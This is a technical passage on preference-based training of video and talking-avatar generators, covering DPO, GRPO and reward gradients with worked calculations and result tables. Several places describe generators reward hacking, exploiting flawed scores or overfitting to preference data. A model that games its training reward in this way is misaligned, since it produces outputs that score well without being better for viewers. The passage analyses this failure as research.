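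- $e^l_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model's error on the rejected video. With this baseline, only the error added since training began counts.

*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) calls $e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the win gap and $e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the lose gap. Ideally, the win gap is negative and the lose gap is positive.

Before the first update the two models are identical, so both gaps are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose that training then lowers the error on the preferred video from 1.00 to 0.90 and raises the error on the rejected video from 1.00 to 1.05. The win gap is −0.10, the lose gap is 0.05, and the bracket equals −0.15. With a constant $\beta$ of 50:

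$$-\tfrac{50}{2} \times (-0.15) = 3.75, \qquad \sigma(3.75) \approx 0.977, \qquad -\log 0.977 \approx 0.023$$

The loss is now close to zero, and this pair has little further influence. The size of the gradient with respect to the bracket is $\frac{\beta}{2}(1-\sigma)$, which has fallen from 12.5 to about 0.57. A larger $\beta$ makes the gradient larger at first but causes it to shrink sooner. Du and colleagues attribute oscillating gradients and unstable training to this sharp drop.

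### Constant or time-dependent β

The derivation calls for $\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$, which shrinks as the noise increases. At $t = 0.8$ the factor is 0.04, so $\beta_t$ is 2 instead of 50. The same four errors then give a very different result:

| At $t = 0.8$, with a bracket of −0.15 | Constant $\beta = 50$ | $\beta(1-t)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effective $\beta$ | 50 | 2 |
| Value inside $\sigma$ | 3.75 | 0.15 |
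| Probability of the preferred video | 0.977 | 0.537 |
| Loss | 0.023 | 0.62 |
| Gradient before training | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient now | 0.57 | 0.46 |

With the time-dependent version, the loss has barely moved. For the loss to reach 0.023, the bracket would have to fall to −3.75, 25 times as far. The error on the preferred video started at 1.00 and can't fall below zero, so at least 2.75 of that change would have to come from a larger error on the rejected video.

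Liu and colleagues found that the time-dependent version led to reward hacking and visible artefacts. Their main explanation is that $\beta$ also sets the strength of the KL penalty, so where $\beta_t$ is close to zero, the penalty does little to keep the generator near the starting model, and the generator overfits to the preference data at high noise levels. They also suggest that varying $\beta$ across noise levels makes training uneven, since the same network weights serve all of them. The gradients in the table are consistent with both explanations. At $t = 0.8$, the time-dependent version starts with a gradient 25 times smaller than the constant version's, but it keeps changing the model long after the constant version's gradient has fallen almost to zero. The paper has no experiment that separates the two explanations, but a constant $\beta$ gave better text alignment at every value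 of $\beta$ the team tried.

### Flow-DPO against two simpler methods

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-DPO with two methods that don't push the generator away from rejected videos. Supervised fine-tuning applies the ordinary flow-matching loss to the preferred videos and ignores the others. Reward-weighted regression uses all the videos but multiplies each one's loss by an exponential of its reward:

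$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0, c)}\,\|v - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2\right]$$

The exponential weight comes from the same ideal solution as DPO. It is always positive, so training moves the generator slightly toward even bad videos.

The starting model was an internal text-to-video generator with one billion parameters. The team trained LoRA adapters with $\beta = 500$, because training all the weights could degrade the model or make it collapse. The table shows results on prompts from VideoGen-Eval. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which VideoReward scored the trained model's video above the starting model's. VBench is a separate automatic benchmark for text-to-video models.

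| Method | VBench total | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.19 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.31 | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 82.27 | 59.05 | 69.70 | 48.35 |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta(1-t)^2$ | 80.90 | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 |
| Flow-DPO, constant $\beta$ | 83.41 | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 |

The time-dependent version did very well on visual and motion quality, but it lost to the starting model on text alignment in almost three quarters of cases, and its VBench total fell. The constant version was the only one to beat the starting model on every measure. But on a harder set of prompts, its win rate for motion quality was 71.43%, below both supervised fine-tuning (76.06%) and reward-weighted regression (78.87%).

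When the team trained for text alignment alone, the time-dependent version still won 55.95% of text-alignment comparisons on VideoGen-Eval, compared with 65.49% for the constant version. The damage in the first experiment may therefore depend on combining several goals in one label, where gains in visual and motion quality could outweigh a loss in text alignment.

VideoReward also chose the winners in the training data, so the win rates mainly measure how well each method trained the generator to match that model's preferences. Human reviewers confirmed for Liu and colleagues that the constant version improved on the starting model. Liu and colleagues also found that too much Flow-DPO training seriously damaged the videos even as particular scores improved.

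### Hallo4: preference pairs for talking portraits

*Hallo4* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, May 2025) applied DPO to talking portraits, using what it describes as the first preference dataset for this purpose. The system animates a portrait from speech and, optionally, a moving skeleton that controls the upper body. Its main version builds on Wan2.1.

For each audio clip, the team generated videos with five existing systems: SadTalker, AniPortrait, EchoMimic-v2, FantasyTalking and Hallo3. Annotators gave each video two ratings from 1 to 5. One, for motion-video alignment, covered how well the lips matched the speech and the body moved with its rhythm. The other, for portrait fidelity, covered whether expressions and head poses suited the speech, and how natural and realistic the result looked. Despite its name, portrait fidelity didn't include likeness to the person in the portrait. The average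 of the two ratings became the video's score:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{fidelity}})$$

The team paired the highest-scoring video for each clip with the lowest-scoring one and dropped pairs whose scores were close. This left 20,000 pairs.

Training on the pairs ran for 12,000 iterations with a batch size of 8, or nearly five passes through the data. The team set $\beta$ to 2,500 and the learning rate to $10^{-8}$, a thousandth of the rate in the previous training phase. Their loss has the same four error terms as Flow-DPO. It also has a weight that varies with $t$, but they don't specify the weight's form.

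The team tested each choice on Celeb-V, a collection of celebrity videos recorded in varied conditions. Besides Sync-C, they report four metrics for which lower is better. Sync-D is SyncNet's measure of the distance between lips and sound. FID compares the statistics of generated and real frames, FVD does the same for whole clips, and E-FID for facial expressions.

| Training | Sync-C | Sync-D | E-FID | FID | FVD |
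|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.326 | 8.391 | 21.065 | 59.007 | 541.201 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.387 | 8.352 | 21.432 | 59.377 | 540.443 |
| DPO, motion ratings only | 5.651 | 7.873 | 19.526 | 55.220 | 518.380 |
| DPO, both ratings | 5.689 | 7.853 | 18.998 | 58.815 | 538.396 |

DPO raised Sync-C by 0.363, about six times the gain from supervised fine-tuning. The starting model already scored above real Celeb-V footage (4.550), so a further rise doesn't necessarily mean more lifelike lip movement. In Cui and colleagues' results, E-FID got worse after fine-tuning, although they write that it improved slightly.

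Motion ratings alone produced about 90% of the gain in Sync-C. Adding the fidelity ratings improved expression further but undid 95% of the improvement in FID and 88% of the improvement in FVD. Cui and colleagues call the combination the optimal balance, which is true only if lip sync and expression matter more than FID and FVD.

The loss is surprising because the fidelity ratings were meant to cover picture quality. Averaging the ratings may be responsible, because a video with a livelier face and a slightly worse picture can score higher than one with a less lively face and a slightly better picture. Alternatively, FID and FVD may not match what annotators consider realistic. The team reports one result per setting, with no range across repeated runs, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

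### Which videos to pair

Five videos with different scores allow up to ten pairs. Cui and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among them:

| Pairing rule | Pairs per clip | Sync-C | Sync-D | E-FID | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every better video against every worse one | 10 | 5.341 | 8.197 | 20.199 | 58.947 | 541.684 |
| The best against each of the others | 4 | 5.506 | 8.086 | 19.990 | 61.371 | 530.853 |
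| Each of the others against the worst | 4 | 5.401 | 8.214 | 19.944 | 58.959 | 588.209 |
| The best against the worst | 1 | 5.689 | 7.853 | 18.998 | 58.815 | 538.396 |

Training on only the most contrasting pair gave the best result on every measure except FVD. Training on all ten pairs barely changed Sync-C. DPO pulls the generator towards the winner of every pair, but in six of the ten pairs the winner is not the best video available, and in one it is the second worst.

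Small differences in quality also make labels less reliable. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar experiment with images, in which training on pairs with the largest score differences improved the model more, while training on those with the smallest made it worse. This happens because DPO treats every pair alike, even when the difference in scores is smaller than the noise in the ratings.

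### How much of Hallo4's improvement comes from DPO?

The main version also has a new module for feeding motion into the network, but a second version adds only DPO to Hallo, an earlier portrait model. On Celeb-V, adding DPO raised Sync-C from 4.880 to 5.480 and lowered E-FID from 27.252 to 19.627. FID and FVD also improved, but Sync-D worsened from 8.189 to 8.389, so the two SyncNet measures conflict on whether lip sync improved.

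Participants in a user study rated 200 samples on a five-point scale. Hallo4 received 4.60 for lip synchronisation and 4.43 for portrait fidelity, compared with 4.18 and 4.13 for Sonic, the strongest competitor. But the study didn't include Hallo4 without DPO, so the evidence for DPO comes from automatic scores, none of which measures how closely the generated face resembles the person in the portrait.

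Later projects have tried to reduce manual rating. *FantasyTalking2* (2025) uses a trained critic to judge the pairs. *JavisDiT++* (2026), which generates sound and video together, uses several reward models to build about 25,000 pairs and includes real recordings among the candidates.

### When the winner is a poor video

Preference labels only rank one video above another, so DPO treats a winner rated 2 out of 5 as a target, just as it would one rated 5. Pairs with both a clear difference and a high-quality winner can be scarce. Professional annotators spent about ten days labeling 9,788 pairs for Du and colleagues, and only 10.9% met both criteria.

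One method uses real videos as the preferred examples. For each recording, the generator makes its own version from the same prompt and reference image, which becomes the rejected video. Nobody has to label these pairs. For a talking avatar, a recording would also guarantee that the preferred video shows the right person. However, recordings differ from generated video in many ways that viewers may not care about, such as camera noise and compression, and the generator could learn those too. Another method, DF-DPO, reduces this problem by making the rejected video from the recording itself. Li and colleagues describe editing a copy of the recording to add specific faults, so the two videos differ mainly in those faults.

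Annotators can also be biased towards slow motion, which tends to have fewer artefacts. *DenseDPO* (2025) found this bias when the two videos in a pair started from independent noise, because their movements could differ greatly. In a talking avatar, the same bias would favour a stiff head with cleanly rendered teeth over a lively one with a brief glitch. To reduce it, DenseDPO adds noise to a real video and has the generator restore it twice. The two results have similar motion but differ in detail, and annotators compare them segment by segment.

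### When other generators make the pairs

In the ideal solution, DPO only changes how often the generator produces videos it could already make. But all the videos in Hallo4's pairs came from other systems. If SadTalker often lost because its heads barely move, for instance, much of the training would teach the generator to avoid a fault it may not have.

Han and colleagues tested this in FlowCPO, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it either on pairs it had generated or on a public dataset of images from other models. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on only the preferred images. GenEval measures whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, and the second score measures whether text in the image is correct.

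| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Own images, winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Own images, Flow-DPO | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Other models' images, winners only | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Other models' images, Flow-DPO | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Learning from rejected images helped the generator when it had made the images itself. When other models had made them, Flow-DPO barely improved on the starting model and did worse than imitating the preferred images. Han and colleagues advise against comparing scores across the two datasets, because they built the generator's own pairs separately for each skill, whereas the public dataset covers general preferences. The methods can still be compared within each dataset, so the reversal in their ranking is informative.

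Training on preference pairs can work even when the videos come from other generators. Hallo4 and Liu and colleagues' Flow-DPO both used such videos and outperformed supervised fine-tuning. Flow-DPO's pairs came from the VideoReward dataset. For talking avatars, no one has tested whether the generator's own videos would have worked better.

### When both errors grow

The Flow-DPO loss depends only on the difference between the win gap and the lose gap. In the earlier example, the error on the preferred video fell to 0.90 and the error on the rejected one rose to 1.05. If the errors had instead risen to 1.10 and 1.25, the bracket would still be −0.15 and the loss would still be 0.023, but the generator would have become worse at predicting both videos.

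This happens in practice. When Fu and colleagues trained an image generator with Diffusion-DPO, the errors on both winners and losers tended to rise while the difference between them moved in the intended direction. Du and colleagues saw video training collapse into grid-like blur. Their remedy adds the error on the preferred video to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Reg\text{-}DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho\,\|v^w - v_\theta(x^w_t, t)\|^2$$

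The weight $\rho$ controls how strongly this term keeps the generator close to the preferred video. Fu and colleagues instead weaken the push away from the rejected video whenever it would increase the error on the preferred one.

A toy experiment in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao et al., 2026) shows how far the practical loss can depart from the ideal solution. A small flow-matching model was trained to generate points on a curved surface, with two bumps then marked as preferred and the dip between them as rejected. With $\beta = 1$, Flow-DPO put 92% of its points in the preferred regions, but none of them lay on the surface. With $\beta = 100$, 88.2% stayed on the surface, but only 43.4% reached the preferred regions. Adding an error term for the preferred points at $\beta = 1$ put 91.7% in the preferred regions and kept 88.5% on the surface. Fine-tuning on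 the preferred points alone did about as well, with 93.6% in the preferred regions and 88.3% on the surface.

The team found a similar problem when they trained Stable Diffusion on pairs labeled for correct text. These labels cover only part of the image, as a lip-sync label covers only part of a talking avatar. Flow-DPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70, but the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.46 and an image-quality score fell from 8.68 to 6.83. Adding the winner term raised text accuracy to 0.88 and brought the other two scores slightly above their starting values. Compared with adding the winner term, fine-tuning on winners alone gave lower text accuracy (0.74) but higher GenEval (0.70) and image-quality (9.59) scores.

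## Training against a score: sampled groups and reward gradients

DPO learns from videos that exist before training begins. Two other methods improve the generator by scoring new videos it makes during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares the scores of several videos made from the same inputs. Reward-gradient training calculates how small changes to a video would affect its score, then adjusts the generator to produce the changes that raise the score.

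### Why the sampler must become random

GRPO treats denoising as a series of choices. At each step, the generator takes a noisy latent and chooses a slightly cleaner one. Training makes the choices that led to high-scoring videos more likely.

The usual sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$, so each noisy latent leads to exactly one next latent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flow-GRPO* that this causes two problems. The generator explores little, because only the starting noise varies. GRPO also needs the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation for a deterministic process.

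Their solution is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh randomness at every step:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. With $\sigma_t = 0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary denoising step. The expression $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$, which also appeared in the derivation of Flow-DPO, is the generator's estimate of the noise in the latent. Each step therefore removes a little more of the estimated noise than the ordinary step does and adds new noise in its place. These two changes balance, so individual videos differ, but the latents at every noise level have the same distribution as under ordinary denoising, apart from errors that come from taking steps of finite size.

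In the single-value example from the first section, the mixture is −0.1, the velocity is −1.2 and $t$ is 0.75. An ordinary step of size 0.1 leads to 0.02. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = 0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which is about 1.21 here. The extra correction moves the result to 0.059, and the sampler now draws the next value from a Gaussian with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.38.

That makes the probability of a step easy to compute. If $\mu_\theta$ is the centre of the Gaussian, then:

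$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta t} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the sampler drew 0.40 and the video scored well. If an update moves the centre from 0.059 to 0.10, the probability density at 0.40 rises by about 9%. GRPO makes many small shifts like this across the whole latent.

Adding noise this way is the usual approach, but *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and avoids the conversion to an SDE.

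### From scores to advantages

For each set of inputs, GRPO generates a group of videos and scores them. It then turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage, the number of standard deviations by which the video beats the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four videos of the same avatar score 0.82, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.90. The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is about 0.037.

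| Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | −0.02 | −0.53 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.04 | −1.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.60 |

Training makes the fourth video more probable and the first and third less probable. The second has no direct effect, though its score counted toward the average. Because GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline, it doesn't need the separate value network that older reinforcement learning methods train to predict scores.

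Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the scores were 0.838, 0.840, 0.836 and 0.846, every gap would be a tenth as large, but the advantages would be the same. A difference of 0.01 may be smaller than the reward model's error, yet it would affect training as much as the larger gap did. The best video in a group also gets a positive advantage even if all four are poor.

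To limit the size of each update, GRPO compares the step probabilities of the current generator with those of the version that made the videos. It maximises the following quantity, averaged over videos and denoising steps:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c)}$$

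In the earlier example, $\rho$ is 1.09. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the objective stops increasing once $\rho$ rises above 1.05 for a step from a video with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.95 for a step from a video with a negative one.

Flow-GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty. Since the trained model and the starting model take Gaussian steps of the same width, the penalty has an exact formula:

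$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

Here $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the centre of the starting model's Gaussian. The two centres differ only because the models predict different velocities, so the penalty grows with the squared difference between those predictions. Computing the penalty takes one extra run of the starting model per step.

### Flow-GRPO on images

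Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO only on images and named video as future work. They started with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used groups of 24 images. Training raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. In a separate run, the accuracy of text in images rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

The team generated training images in 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. These images had blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better. The finished model still used 40 steps.

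The amount of noise also mattered. With too little, the images in a group were so similar that the reward rose slowly. Far too much noise ruined the images, so they all scored zero and training failed.

The KL penalty had little effect on the scores used for training, but it helped preserve image quality and variety. Without it, the GenEval score still reached 0.95, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, quality fell only to 4.01. When the reward was a model of human preferences, quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noise led to nearly identical images. The penalty prevented this but made training take longer.

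### DanceGRPO on video

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to video. They trained HunyuanVideo, which makes video from text, and SkyReels-I2V, which animates an image. The scores came from VideoReward, which their paper calls VideoAlign. They left out its text-alignment score because that score was unstable in training.

On HunyuanVideo, the visual-quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion-quality score from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues report these gains as 56% and 181%, but the percentages are misleading. VideoReward's scale has an arbitrary zero point, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In points, the two gains are almost equal, at 2.52 and 2.48. VideoReward also supplied both the training signal and the test, so higher scores don't by themselves establish that the videos improved. However, when the team asked human artists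 to compare videos from 200 prompts, the artists preferred those from the trained model.

SkyReels-I2V is closer to a talking-avatar model, since it starts from a picture. Xue and colleagues reasoned that the input image already determines how the video looks, so they trained the model only for motion quality, which rose by 91%. That reasoning is weaker for avatars, whose faces can drift from the input image as a video goes on.

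Two of their design choices matter especially for video. First, all videos in a group start from the same noise and differ only through the randomness of later steps. When each video had its own starting noise, training became unstable and the generator exploited the reward. Second, the team combines several reward models by adding advantages instead of raw scores, which puts the rewards on the same scale. In a sum of raw scores, a score that varies by 0.5 within a group would dominate one that varies by 0.01.

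Unlike Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO has no KL penalty by default, because its team saw little difference without one. The two teams used different models and rewards, so their results don't show whether a talking-avatar model needs the penalty.

### Following the gradient of a score

GRPO learns which of its videos scored better, but not what made them better. Reward-gradient training gets more information from each video by differentiating the score itself. If $V$ is the decoded video and $x_0$ its latent, the chain rule gives:

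$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial V}\cdot\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor gives the effect of each pixel on the score. The second converts those effects, through the decoder, into changes to the latent. The third converts those changes, through the generator, into changes to its weights. For example, if slightly darker gaps between the fingers would raise the score, the gradient pushes the weights toward producing them, so training doesn't have to find a better video by chance.

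This takes a great deal of memory because computing a gradient requires the intermediate results of every network along the chain. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that training must keep the reward model, the decoder and every denoising step in memory. Multiplying derivatives across many steps can also amplify small instabilities. GRPO avoids both problems because each denoising step has its own probability, and the gradient never passes through the decoder or the reward model.

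The score must also be differentiable, meaning that a small change to the pixels produces a small, computable change in the score. Face similarity is differentiable because ArcFace is a neural network. A count of fingers or an annotator's yes/no answer is not, because it stays the same until it jumps. GRPO can use non-differentiable scores, and Xue and colleagues successfully trained an image model with it on rewards that were either 0 or 1.

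### InfinityHuman's hand reward

*InfinityHuman* (Li, Xie and colleagues, CVPR 2026) generates a person's upper body or whole body from an image and speech. It applies reward gradients to the hands, one of the hardest parts of a talking avatar, because they are small and move quickly, and viewers readily notice an extra finger.

Ten professional annotators worked through 40,000 candidate images and produced 10,000 labelled examples of good and distorted hands. The team used these to fine-tune MPS, an existing model of human preferences for images. During training, the system decodes its low-resolution video, picks one frame $X$ at random and minimises:

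$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hand}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,T - r_{\mathrm{hand}}(X, c)\,]$$

The paper calls $T$ a quality threshold. In the loss as printed, however, $T$ is a constant that doesn't affect the gradient, so training always pushes the score higher. $T$ would act as a threshold only if the loss stopped at zero once the score reached it.

Scoring a single frame means that the reward model needs to process only one image. It also means that the reward carries no information about movement, and a hand that looks correct in every frame but jumps between them would get full marks. Li, Xie and colleagues removed the hand reward to measure its effect:

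| Measure | Without the hand reward | With the hand reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hand keypoint confidence (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Face similarity (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| FVD, for whole clips (lower is better) | 844.57 | 758.98 |
| FID, for single frames (lower is better) | 86.32 | 91.74 |

Hand keypoint confidence, which measures how certain a detector is about the position of the finger joints, improved only slightly. Face similarity rose by the same amount, although the reward concerns only hands, which suggests that some of these differences may be chance. FID got about 6% worse, so overall frame quality didn't improve along with the hands. The table has only one result per setting and no human ratings.

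### One score for a whole clip

InfinityHuman's reward concerns a specific part of the body, but most scores for GRPO cover an entire video, which creates a credit assignment problem. Suppose an avatar speaks well for five seconds but its lips slip on one word, and the video gets an advantage of −1.07. GRPO then makes everything in the video less probable, including the natural eyes, the steady background and the correctly pronounced words. Over many groups, these errors tend to cancel out because good eyes also appear in videos with positive advantages, but this requires many samples, and each one takes a lot of compute to generate.

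Denoising steps have the same problem because they all receive the same advantage. In Xue and colleagues' experiments with a single-image version of HunyuanVideo, the noisiest 30% of steps contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, but training on those steps alone did worse than training on all of them. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses how to divide credit among the steps.

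### Giving credit to parts of a video

Wang, Qian and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that assigns credit to regions and moments in a video. It uses the gradient of the score only to decide where GRPO should act.

1. A language model turns each prompt into five yes/no questions, such as whether dark sunglasses are visible on the face.
2. Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model that stays fixed throughout, looks at 20 frames of the video. The reward is the average log-probability it assigns to the correct answers.
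3. The method compares four videos and calculates one advantage for each, as in ordinary GRPO.
4. For each question, it computes how strongly each part of the video affects the answer. It ignores whether the effect is positive or negative and scales the results into weights that add up to one.
5. GRPO uses these weights when it combines the probabilities of different parts of the latent.

If a video has four regions and an advantage of −1.07, ordinary GRPO gives each region a quarter of the update, or −0.27. With weights of 0.7 for the mouth and 0.1 for each other region, the mouth gets −0.75 and the others get −0.11 each. The gradient stops at the region weights and doesn't pass through the generator, so the method avoids the extra memory that reward-gradient training needs.

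The team trained HunyuanVideo-1.5 for 100 updates and tested it on VBench-2.0, an automatic benchmark that covers creativity, common sense, controllability, human figures and physics. Before this training, the model scored 54.09. The samplers in the table differ in how they add noise. SAGE comes from another GRPO method published in 2026.

| Reward model | Sampler | Ordinary GRPO | With token-level credit |
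|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | SAGE | 54.54 | 57.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Flow-GRPO | 53.79 | 56.71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | DanceGRPO | 50.84 | 53.52 |
| VideoReward | SAGE | 54.18 | 55.54 |
| VideoReward | Flow-GRPO | 55.07 | 55.82 |
| VideoReward | DanceGRPO | 48.02 | 50.30 |

Token-level credit helped in every case, but ordinary GRPO beat the starting model in only three of six settings, each time by less than one point. DanceGRPO's large gains were measured with the same score that guided its training, while these results come from an independent benchmark. However, 100 updates is a short run, and the samplers may need different settings for this model.

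Eight annotators compared only how well the videos matched their prompts, without knowing which method had made each one. They preferred token-level credit in 36.3% of comparisons and ordinary GRPO in 23.3%, and the rest were ties.

It is less clear how precisely the weights locate a fault. When Wang, Qian and colleagues placed two videos side by side and asked about an object in one of them, only 52.7% of the weight fell on the correct side, compared with the 50% that uniform weights would give. Changing the question mainly shifted weight between frames. The benchmark results fit this pattern, since weighting whole frames produced 1.93 of the 3.15 points gained with Qwen and SAGE.

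The model's input is also limited to about 2,500 pixels per frame, so a mouth that fills 0.5% of the frame would cover about a dozen pixels. The method could perhaps identify when an avatar's face goes wrong, but judging lip shapes would need closer crops or a specialised reward model. No one has yet tested the method on talking avatars.

### Cost, data and flawed scores compared with DPO

GRPO requires generating many new videos during training. DanceGRPO's standard settings use 32 prompts with 12 samples each, or 384 samples per iteration. After about 105 iterations, training would have generated more videos than the 40,000 in Hallo4's preference pairs. DanceGRPO used 64 H800 GPUs for text-to-video training. Token-level credit adds to the time. In one comparison, updates took 786 seconds instead of 666, although the two runs also differed in other settings. Reward gradients need fewer samples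 to find a direction for improvement, but they use much more memory per sample.

The methods also require different forms of human judgement. DPO needs preference pairs, ideally of videos from the generator being trained. GRPO and reward gradients need a reward model, which can score new videos without further labelling. A developer who already has a good reward model can therefore train on new voices and faces using only audio and reference footage. But since VideoReward can't score likeness or lip synchronisation, an avatar developer may have to collect labels anyway.

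In direct comparisons, methods that train on new samples raised scores more than DPO did. Flow-GRPO outperformed Flow-DPO on images by a wide margin, even when DPO regularly received new pairs from the updated generator. Xue and colleagues compared three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, using a score that predicts human preferences. GRPO raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, reward gradients to 0.357 and DPO only to 0.241. They trained and evaluated each method on the same score, so the results rank the methods only by how effectively they raise a score, regardless of how good that score is.

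That effectiveness is also a risk when the score is flawed. In DPO, a reward model's mistakes affect training only through a fixed set of labels, whereas in GRPO the generator keeps producing new videos and moves towards whatever scores well, including videos unlike any the reward model learned from. With reward gradients, the generator can learn to exploit flaws even faster, because the gradients show which pixel changes raise the score, whether or not a viewer would see an improvement.

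### The last training stage of Avatar V

HeyGen combines GRPO and DPO in the final stage of *Avatar V*. GRPO is the main method, with rewards for identity fidelity, natural movement and visual quality. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to its state before this stage, to preserve what it had already learned. DPO complements GRPO and trains the generator on pairs that HeyGen's annotators compare.

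This stage comes after distillation, which reduces the compute needed for each sample. This helps because the method needs many samples. HeyGen's finished system also uses a random sampler. At each of its 24 steps, it removes more noise than necessary and then adds some back, which HeyGen found gives clearer teeth and hands. The company doesn't state whether GRPO uses the same sampler during training.

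HeyGen describes the stage in a single paragraph that doesn't specify how the three rewards work, how they are weighted, how large the groups are or how strong the KL penalty is. The report has no ablation that isolates this stage, so it is also unknown whether DPO added anything to GRPO or whether one reward improved at the expense of another.

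## Identity fidelity: what it means and how it is rewarded

A developer who rewards identity fidelity, as HeyGen does for *Avatar V*, has to turn it into a number. This is difficult because people recognise each other by more than the shape of a face. A friend may recognise someone in a blurred video by the pause before an answer, and may find a sharp, accurate face unconvincing if it doesn't talk like that person.

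### Looks and manner

*Avatar V* divides identity into two parts. Static identity consists of features that hardly change while a person talks, such as face shape, teeth, skin texture and wrinkles. Dynamic identity is the person's manner, including speech rhythm, how far the mouth opens, habitual small expressions, way of smiling and gestures while talking. Some features belong to both, such as a dimple, which depends on anatomy but may appear only when the person smiles.

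HeyGen also counts hairstyle and accessories as static identity, which is debatable, since people remain recognisable after a haircut. *AnyID* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that makes videos of a person from several images or clips, and treats hairstyle, clothing and accessories as separate elements that a user can keep or change. This division suits talking avatars better, because customers may want to appear in new clothes.

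Two people who say the same sounds move their mouths differently, so an avatar can have accurate lip synchronisation and still not move its mouth the way the person does. Avatar V's generator has a separate motion stream to capture how the person moves. It learns to predict a representation of the person's movement and also receives such a representation as input.

Reference footage limits how much of either part a generator can reproduce. *Generate Your Talking Avatar from Video Reference* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes TAVR, HeyGen's smaller avatar model. With 12 reference frames, TAVR invented teeth that the footage didn't show, but it generated them correctly with 48 frames, which covered more moments of speech. In similar examples from Wang and colleagues, a single view left out a mole on the side of a man's nose, and an actor's expression looked wrong until the references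 included it.

### Consistency, likeness to a photograph and copying

A generated face can stay consistent throughout a video without matching the person in the input image. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, which introduced a training method called IPRO. The five-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 scored 0.942 on VBench's measure of subject consistency, but its faces had an average similarity of only 0.379 to the input image. The gap between these scores means little because they were computed with different networks on different test videos. It is more informative that IPRO raised face similarity by 0.167 but subject consistency by only 0.004.

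Comparing neighbouring frames also misses slow drift. Suppose a face's ArcFace embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, turns by one degree per frame. Neighbouring frames have a similarity of 0.9998, but after 60 frames, less than two and a half seconds of video, the similarity to the first frame falls to 0.5. A reward for matching the previous frame could preserve the drift, because each frame would repeat the errors of the one before. When Shen and colleagues added such a reward to IPRO, face similarity rose only from 0.694 to 0.696.

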